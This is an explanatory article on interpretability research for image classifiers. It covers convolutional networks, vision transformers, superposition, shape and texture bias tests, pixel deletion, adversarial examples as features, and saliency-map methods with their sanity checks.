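# Interpretability research on image classifiers and other non-language models, and what it adds to work on language models

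## How image classifiers work and what it means to interpret them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and why it produces its outputs. Much of this research began with image classifiers, which are networks that take an image and score each label in a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Most of it now concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, and borrows much of its vocabulary from the earlier work. Researchers don't yet know how much of what they learned from image classifiers applies to language models.

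An image classifier gets its rules from training, not from a programmer. Training starts with random numbers, called weights, and adjusts them in small steps until the network makes few errors on labeled images. The result is a very long list of weights that a computer can run but that people can't understand just by reading it. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled computer program that somebody has to reverse engineer, and the numbers computed along the way to the program's variables. Trying every input is infeasible, because there are about 10^236 possible images of 28 by 28 pixels even if each pixel is pure black or pure white. Olah points out that programmers face the same problem with ordinary software, and they get around it because the code is a finite description of what the program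 does on all inputs, as the weights are for a network.

### From pixels to scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a gray image, each pixel has one number for its brightness, here from 0 for black to 1 for white. In a color image, each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue.

A convolutional network processes this grid with filters. A filter is a small square of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, adds up the products, and does the same at every other position. Here is a 3×3 filter next to a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right:

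```
  filter          patch
-1   0   1       0  0  1
-2   0   2       0  0  1
-1   0   1       0  0  1
```

Only the right-hand column of the patch contributes, so the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A patch of even brightness gives 0, because the weights add to zero. A horizontal edge (top row black, the other rows white) also gives 0, because the left and right columns cancel. A patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives −4. Sliding the filter over an image in which every row reads 0 0 0 1 1 1 produces rows of 0 4 4 0. These rows form a smaller image that is nonzero only at the vertical edge.

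The network then adds a constant, the bias, and usually applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. After ReLU, this filter responds only to dark-to-light edges. Detecting light-to-dark edges requires another filter with the signs flipped.

Engineers used to design such filters by hand. The one above is the Sobel-Feldman operator, a standard example that also appears in the textbook section *Convolutional Neural Networks*. Networks now learn them in training, as another textbook section, *Convolutions for Images*, demonstrates with a small example. It starts with two random weights, an image, and the edge map that the filter (1, −1) makes from that image. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and after ten steps they are about 1.04 and −0.93.

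A real layer has many filters. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of a color image 32 pixels on a side. A 5×5 filter covers all three colors, so it has 75 weights and a bias, and it produces a 28×28 map. Six filters produce six maps, which researchers call channels. Each filter in the next layer spans all six channels, so it can detect a corner, for example, by combining a vertical edge and a horizontal one. It also draws on a wider area of the image. After two 5×5 layers, each number depends on a 9×9 patch of the original.

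The network that comes up most in neuron-level work on vision is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional classifier. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, introduced it and set a new state of the art with it in that year's ImageNet competition. An image passes through it like this:

| Stage | Height × width | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 |
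| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Further convolution | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| Two Inception modules | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| Five more modules | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| Two more modules | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |
| Average over all positions | 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| Output | 1 × 1 | 1,000 |

An Inception module runs filters of several sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) side by side and stacks the channels they produce. The network reduces the height and width by skipping positions or by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood. By the end, 1,024 numbers describe the whole image. Each label has its own set of 1,024 weights, and the weighted sum of those numbers is the label's raw score, or logit.

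The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With three labels and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A label's probability can therefore rise just because the other logits fell, which is one reason interpretability researchers often study the logit instead.

ImageNet, the dataset behind that competition, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, roughly a hundred of which are kinds of dog. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as truck and frog. MNIST has 70,000 gray images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side.

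### Vision transformers

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Since then, transformers "have taken over", as Li and colleagues put it in their slides. Language models use the same architecture, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible.

The vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. A 224×224 image gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, and each patch holds 768 numbers, three color values per pixel. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no part of the image.

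The vectors then go through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest version, and each layer has two steps. In the attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. It takes the dot product of one patch's query with the keys of all the patches, converts the results into proportions with softmax, and adds the values to that patch's vector in those proportions. This allows information from a patch showing a snout to reach a patch showing an ear at the other end of the image. In the other step, a small network processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the classifier computes its logits from the class token alone, so anything that affects the answer has to reach that token through attention.

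A convolutional network is built to process neighboring pixels together at every layer. A vision transformer has almost none of this structure built in. Its position vectors start out with no information about which patches are neighbors, so it has to learn this during training. This puts it at a disadvantage on smaller datasets. When trained on ImageNet alone, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' models were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, and they caught up or pulled ahead only when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

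### Neurons, features, circuits

A *neuron*, or unit, is one number computed inside a network, and its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input. In a convolutional network, the same computation runs at every position, so people usually treat a whole channel as one neuron. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) counts 1,056 neurons in the first five layers this way, although a single channel in the fifth layer holds 28 × 28 = 784 activations. The neurons it describes range from detectors of edges and color contrast in the first layer to detectors of curves, circles and object boundaries by the fifth.

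A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at one angle or a dog's snout. This definition is loose, but Olah considers several sharper ones and finds problems with most of them. Restricting features to properties that people can put into words would exclude anything else the network represents. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures like "car or cat". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations can be broken down, and admits that this is fuzzier.

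In most of this literature, a feature corresponds to a *direction* in a space with one axis per neuron in a layer. The layer's activations are a point in this space, and the farther the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The direction may line up with an axis, so that a single neuron carries the feature, or it may combine several neurons.

A *circuit* is a set of neurons or other components, with the weights connecting them, that carries out a computation people can describe. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents this idea as testable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

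*Ablation* is a cruder test of the same sort. The researcher sets a component to zero, or to its average value, and runs the network again. Suppose a snout neuron in the last layer has activation 6 and connects to the "beagle" logit with weight 0.5. Zeroing the neuron lowers that logit by 3. The effect of zeroing an earlier neuron is harder to calculate by hand because it passes through the layers after it, so the practical way to find it is to run the network.

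### Three features in two dimensions

Some neurons represent a single feature. Others are harder to interpret because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds both to cats and to the fronts of cars. One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

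The smallest interesting case can be done by hand. Take three features and only two numbers to store them in, and place the features' directions 120 degrees apart:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored point for an input is the sum of the directions of the features present. The dot product of that point with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. Any two of these directions are 120 degrees apart, so their dot product is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. Each feature present therefore interferes with the others, lowering each of their readings by half its own value.

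If only A is present, the stored point is (1, 0) and the readings are 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU both features have half their correct values. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the stored point is (0, 0), so none of the features can be recovered.

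Whether the triangle is better than giving A and B an axis each and dropping C depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently present with probability *p*, has value 1 when present, and there are no biases. Dropping C then gives an average squared error of *p*, and the triangle gives 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. At *p* = 0.05, the error is 0.05 if C is dropped and about 0.004 with the triangle, but at *p* = 0.5 the triangle's error is higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.50. So superposition gives a lower error when features are sparse, meaning rarely present.

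Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn such arrangements in training, without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions than there were features, then reconstruct them. When the features were common, the networks represented only the most important ones, but when the features were sparse, they represented more, with directions arranged in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Superposition never helped networks without the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far this generalizes to real networks. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so large networks have far more room for superposition.

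In the triangle, neither of the two stored numbers responds to just one feature. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so a researcher looking at it alone would see a polysemantic unit. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so finding one doesn't show why it is polysemantic. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this point at length. For example, if two features lie along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both numbers respond to both features. Yet the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than dimensions.

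### How images differ from text

A vision transformer and a language model share most of their architecture. The differences that matter for interpretability are mainly in their inputs and outputs.

Because pixel values vary continuously, a researcher can compute the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, meaning how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The researcher can then change the whole image slightly in the direction that increases the activation. Repeating this produces an image tailored to the neuron. Text can't be adjusted gradually in this way because it is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". A researcher can optimize the vectors that represent tokens, but the result usually doesn't match any actual text.

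Images also have a two-dimensional layout, which convolutional networks preserve. A channel's activations form a map of where in the image it responded, and the weights connecting two channels also form a small picture.

Images also have symmetries that a researcher knows in advance. A photograph of a curve, rotated by 30 degrees, still shows a curve, at an angle known exactly. A researcher can therefore test a claim that a neuron detects curves at one angle by rotating the curve. The neuron's response should fade as the curve turns, and a neuron for the next angle should start responding. The closest equivalent in text is paraphrasing a sentence, which is much less exact.

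A classifier gives one answer per image, from a fixed list of outputs whose meanings its designers chose. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens, adds one to the text and repeats the process, so a single answer may take hundreds of steps.

### Kinds of evidence

Krishna and Kamath (2026), in *Interpretability*, a University of Washington lecture on methods for vision, separate plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which describe what the network actually does. An explanation can easily be one without the other. The main kinds of evidence from image classifiers also answer different questions:

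- Changing the image and watching the scores: which cues does the output depend on? This needs no access to the inside of the network.
- Heat maps, which score each pixel by its supposed influence: which parts of this particular image mattered for this output?
- Feature visualization, which optimizes an image to excite a chosen neuron: what does the neuron respond to most strongly?
- Experiments on people: do such pictures help anyone predict what the network will do?
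- Reading the weights: how does the network compute one feature from earlier ones?
- Sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations in terms of a large learned dictionary: are there cleaner units than neurons?
- Retraining a network with one thing altered: why did its neurons come to mix concepts in the first place?
- Very small networks and datasets: does a method give the right answer where people can check all of it?

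## Changing the image to find which cues a classifier uses

A researcher can learn a good deal about a classifier without looking inside it, by changing one property of an image, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the label changes. If a network recognizes a cow on grass but not the same cow on a beach, its answer depended on the background. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* that a classic version of this method, which sets two cues against each other, comes from experimental psychology.

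Images suit this method because simple edits can change shape, texture, color and background more or less separately. For example, converting a photograph to gray removes its color but keeps the outlines. Researchers can therefore ask whether a classifier relies on an object's outline or its surface, on the object or the scene behind it, and on coarse structure or fine detail. These questions have no obvious counterpart in text.

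### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognize objects mainly by surface texture or, as many researchers had assumed, by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture. But these pictures look very different from the photographs in the training set, so the networks might have failed only because the pictures were unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images in which the shape and texture come from different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

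The study started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were mostly skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured things were often many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the study classified all of these images correctly. Style transfer then combined photographs with textures to produce 1,280 new images. This technique optimizes an image until its content matches one picture and its texture statistics match another, with a neural network measuring both.

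Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture. The score, known as *shape bias*, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 answers that match neither has a shape bias of 20/80, or 25 percent. People scored 95.9 percent. The four networks scored between 17 and 43 percent, and InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) scored 31.2 percent.

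Geirhos and colleagues then used a faster style-transfer method to repaint all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, had a shape bias of 22 percent after ordinary training and 81 percent after training on the repainted images. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture must come largely from the training data.

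A second experiment suggests why ordinary ImageNet has this effect. Networks that can only combine evidence from patches of 9×9 pixels, too small to show most objects' shapes, still had the right label among their top five guesses for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10 percent of the repainted ones. If small patches are nearly enough to classify ordinary images, training on those images does little to make a network learn overall shape.

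### How newer models score

Scores have risen a lot since 2018. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the highest. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave the same images to vision-language models, which reply in words to an image and a written question.

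| Observer | Shape bias (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | 17 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 22 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) | 31 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 43 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, repainted training images | 81 | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Vision-language models, multiple choice | 53–74 | Gavrikov and colleagues |
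| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60 | Wolff and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred test images | 96 | Wolff and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 87 | Wolff and colleagues |
| Imagen | 99 | Wolff and colleagues |

Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify, has a shape bias (a tendency to classify by shape rather than texture) similar to a person's. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks its inputs to 64×64 pixels, which removes fine texture and could explain this bias. Earlier work had suggested that the bias came from learning to generate images. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions, its shape bias rose from 60 to 96 percent without any change to its weights. A standard ResNet-101 reached about 80 percent the same way. A high shape bias can therefore result simply from removing texture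 before the image reaches the network.

Blurring images during training can also increase a network's shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose early training images are degraded to imitate infant sight, and Wolff and colleagues call these networks' shape bias competitive.

For the vision-language models of 2026, the most informative results concern other cues. Gavrikov and colleagues (2026) made seven kinds of image in which two cues conflict, including left against right, foreground against background, coarse against fine detail, and an object against a word printed over it. They collected ten human answers per image. The models did not share a common pattern of preferences. People chose the coarse detail 79.5 percent of the time, while no model chose it more than 61 percent of the time. When a word was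 printed over an object, the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the object in 29 percent of cases and the largest in 96.5 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for people.

### Preferring texture and needing it

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that shape bias, because it is a ratio, hides how often a model recognizes either cue. A model that gets the shape right on 8 percent of images and the texture on 2 percent has the same shape bias as one that gets 80 and 20. This matters in practice because many of the conflict images are hard to recognize. When convolutional networks could choose from all their ImageNet labels, they named the shape in only 4 percent of cases and the texture in 21 percent. People also had trouble with the textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the study's participants was 0.73 for the shapes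 and 0.29 for the textures.

The standard test also favors texture over shape, because style transfer puts the texture on the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raises ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on stylized images raises it on the standard test.

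Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise a more basic objection to conflict tests. These tests show which of two cues a network follows when the cues indicate different classes. In ordinary photographs the cues indicate the same class, and a network may rely heavily on a cue that it doesn't follow in a conflict. So they suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed color by converting the images to gray. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

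| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

On this test, the basic ResNet-50 depends most on local shape. Better training removes much of this dependence without changing the architecture. The cues a network relies on also vary with subject matter. Networks for satellite images depended more on texture, and those for medical images more on color.

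Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that shuffling 36 pieces may simply be a harsher edit than smoothing. They try to put both kinds of damage on one scale. For each edit, they compute a fixed set of hand-designed features and the ratio *J* of the spread between categories to the spread within them. The damage is

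1 − *J*(edited) / *J*(original)

so if *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. They then compared blur, which removes texture, with a warping of the image that disrupts shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blur, which points back to texture.

It's hard to call this a refutation, because Jiang and colleagues changed the edits as well as matching their strength. Burgert and colleagues' own measurements show that Gaussian blur destroys more shape information than their edge-preserving filter, so some of the drop in performance under blur may come from lost shape information. Edits that do equal damage to hand-designed features may also do unequal damage to the features a network uses. The evidence supports the claim that ordinary ImageNet training produces convolutional networks that follow texture when it conflicts with shape, which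 is narrower than the claim that "networks see texture". Which cue these networks need more on ordinary photographs depends on how researchers remove each one.

### Deleting pixels until little is left

A researcher can delete pixels to see which ones the network doesn't need, without choosing a cue in advance. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach. For CIFAR-10 images, its procedure masks each remaining pixel in turn, removes the one whose absence lowers the network's confidence least, and repeats. The result is the subset of pixels that remained longest. ImageNet photographs have too many pixels to test one at a time, so for them the procedure uses gradients to choose batches of pixels to remove.

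On CIFAR-10, classifiers needed an average of less than 5 percent of an image's pixels to reach 99 percent confidence. Five percent is about 51 pixels, scattered over a blank background. One ResNet-18 classified these reduced images with 94.8 percent accuracy, compared with about 95 percent on full images. Four people got 19.2 percent right on the same task, where guessing would get 10 percent. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9 percent of the image to reach 90 percent confidence, and the pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate's edge and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

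Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*: the network finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They argue that the pixels carry real statistical signals, because new networks trained only on the 5 percent subsets classified such subsets of test images almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify full images. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the original network's answer guided the choice of pixels, so the pattern of remaining pixels can reveal that answer. Networks trained on random subsets of the same size, which don't have this problem, reached 50 to 54 percent accuracy. That is far above chance, so the subsets carry some signal, but much less than the first result suggests.

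The subsets are also specific to one network. When Carter and colleagues gave the ResNet-18's subsets to a second ResNet-18 trained from a different random initialization, accuracy fell to 25.8 percent. Averaging several networks made the necessary subsets larger, presumably because the same pixels then had to be sufficient for all of them.

### Adversarial examples as training data

An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network mislabel it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these changes contain patterns that also predict the label in ordinary images. Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as malfunctions before then.

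Their definitions assume two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and −1, and count as a feature any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. A feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the most harmful small change allowed to each image. Suppose the average is 0.3 and the adversary can lower *y*·*f*(*x*) by 0.5 on every image. The average becomes −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust, and a classifier can still learn it because ordinary training selects only for usefulness.

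To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabeled:

1. Take a training image, say a dog, and pick a target class at random, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Store the image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".

They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels. It got 63.3 percent right on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9 percent right, compared with 96.6 percent. The visible content of the training images was almost useless for predicting their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the invisible changes.

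Gabriel Goh, a researcher who published a response to the paper, found that the changes slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, so the visible content still gives a little information about the labels. A second version of the experiment addresses this by making the target depend on the original class, so that every dog image might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from visible content would then label dogs in the test set as cats and do worse than chance. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the reduced ImageNet.

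Preetum Nakkiran, another respondent, constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the exceptions "adversarial bugs" and separates them from examples that exploit predictive features.

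Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a different challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They extracted non-robust features from a network trained with labels and used them to train networks in other ways, for example by matching two altered copies of an image or by removing noise. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, training with labels on these features alone gave 65 percent of the accuracy that training on ordinary images gives, compared with 7 percent for matching copies and 14 percent for removing noise. Robust features gave at least 67 percent under every method. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

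That is a good reason not to think of these features as hidden facts about cats and dogs, but it matters less for interpreting an ordinary classifier, which was trained with labels and so can use these shortcuts. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

### Inside the network, and off the list

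Changing the image can show that a cue affects the network's answer, but not how the network computes that answer. Two networks with the same shape bias might detect shape in different ways. If changing a cue has no effect, the network may not represent the cue, or it may represent the cue without using it.

Gavrikov and colleagues ran into this in 2026 when they tried to change the models' preferences by rewording the question. Asking about the left half of the image worked almost perfectly, while asking about one color channel did very little. To find out why, they had to look inside the models, so they trained probes on every layer. A probe is a simple linear classifier that tries to read a cue from a network's activations. At their best layer, the probes recovered the left and right cues with 96 to 99 percent accuracy, but the color-channel cues with at most 49 percent. In-context examples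 failed for a different reason. Given five examples in which the printed word was the right answer, the models could usually state the rule but mostly didn't follow it.

The other limitation is that researchers vary only the cues they think of. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs where a dermatologist already suspected cancer. A test of shape, texture and color would have missed this. Researchers know all the relevant cues only when they build the data themselves, for instance by adding a known shortcut to evaluate explanation methods or by stacking MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Deleting pixels and training on adversarial examples don't require a list of cues, but they tend to reveal scattered dots and faint noise that nobody can name.

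## Heat maps of influential pixels and how they were tested

Attribution maps, the heat maps that score pixels by their supposed influence on an output, don't require a list of cues either. If a skin-cancer classifier relies on rulers, a good map of a photograph containing a ruler should be bright on the ruler. But the many ways to compute such a map give different results, most of which look reasonable.

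### Ways to score a pixel

The simplest method is the plain gradient. Write *S*(*x*) for the logit of the chosen label on image *x*. The score of pixel *i* is

∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

which is how fast the logit would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives this number for every pixel. For color images, Krishna and Kamath take the absolute value and keep the largest of the three color scores.

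The gradient only describes very small changes. This is a problem when the output has saturated, meaning that it has stopped rising because the evidence is already sufficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a network that has one input, and their example extends easily to two pixels. Suppose the logit is

*S*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂)

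so that it equals the sum of the two brightness values until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. In an image with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5, the sum is 1.5. Changing either pixel slightly leaves the logit at 1, so both gradients are 0 and the map is blank. Yet the logit of an all-black image is 0, so the two pixels clearly made a difference.

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, fades the image in from a baseline image *x*′, usually black, and averages the gradient along the way:

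IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example, the pixels are α and 0.5α when a fraction α of the image has faded in, and their sum is 1.5α. Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 2/3 and 0 after that, so both average 2/3. The scores are 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 and 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33. They add up to 1, the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's. This property is called completeness, and integrated gradients have it for essentially any network. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

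Occlusion is a cruder method that covers part of the image and measures how far the logit drops. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the logit from 1 to 0.5, and blacking out the second leaves it at 1, so the pixels' occlusion scores are 0.5 and 0. The three methods give different results for this two-input network, even though each is calculated correctly, because they define "influence" differently.

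Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms. For example, a pixel that the function doesn't depend on should score zero, and two interchangeable pixels with equal values should score the same. They argue that fading in all pixels together is the only path from baseline to image that guarantees this equal treatment. Brightening the first pixel fully before starting on the second would give the scores 1 and 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new versions. But the axioms don't determine which baseline to use. With a black baseline, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the pixels of a black cat score zero no matter how much the network relies on them.

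Grad-CAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), scores positions in the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. Let *A*ᵏ be the map of activations in channel *k*, with *Z* positions. The method averages the gradient over those positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the channels in these proportions, and sets negative values to zero:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏ)

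In InceptionV1, the last layer has 7×7 = 49 positions, and the logit is a weighted sum of each channel's average over those positions. If a snout channel has weight 0.5 for "beagle", then αₖ is 0.5/49, and a position where the channel's activation is 6 adds 3/49 to the map. Before the ReLU, the map's 49 values sum to the logit minus its bias. The map is coarse because each position corresponds to a 32×32-pixel block.

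Two variants of the gradient also matter for the tests. Guided Backprop sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU, which gives crisp outlines. SmoothGrad averages the heat maps computed from many noisy copies of the image.

### Randomizing the weights

An edge detector also produces crisp outlines, without using a neural network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found its output very similar to some attribution maps and designed two tests to tell them apart. In one, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random numbers, working block by block from the output down until all the weights were random. They compared each new map with the original. In the other, they trained networks on MNIST and on similar images of clothing after shuffling all the labels. These networks memorized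 more than 95 percent of their training labels but could only guess on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which is the product of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM, failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks had been randomized.

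Adebayo and colleagues explain the persistent outlines with two simple models. If the network is linear with weights *w* and the baseline is black, a pixel's integrated-gradients score is *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the photograph. If the network has a single 3×3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so even an untrained filter produces a map of edges.

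Defenders of the methods have questioned what a failure means. Sundararajan and Taly defended integrated gradients in *A Note about* (2018), showing that the sum of the scores in each map changed as the layers became random. The method passes when the scores keep their positive and negative signs, so the problem lies in how people display the maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. When an image contains only one object, a map has little else to outline. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, trained networks' maps highlighted the right object and looked different from a random network's. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed this version of the test.

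Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticize the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly on the test. The method passes the output score backward through the layers and divides it among the inputs. The paper proves that a method producing uncorrelated noise would pass with nearly the best possible score, because the usual similarity measure depends on the covariance between the two maps.

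Binder and colleagues also point out that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behavior intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should still give the lake low scores. In a ResNet-34, which has connections that carry activations past each layer unchanged, the logits before and after randomizing a layer were clearly correlated. When they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the network's score fell, Guided Backprop and relevance propagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients.

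These replies show that the test can't rank methods, since noise can pass and a faithful map can partly fail. They are less convincing as a defense of Guided Backprop on ordinary photographs, because its maps also stayed the same when every layer was random, and the argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply there. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't be used to find out what is wrong with the trained one.

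### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether accuracy falls. But accuracy falls anyway, because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that deleting a random 90 percent of pixels lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images with the same deletions reached 63.53 percent, so most of the useful information was still there.

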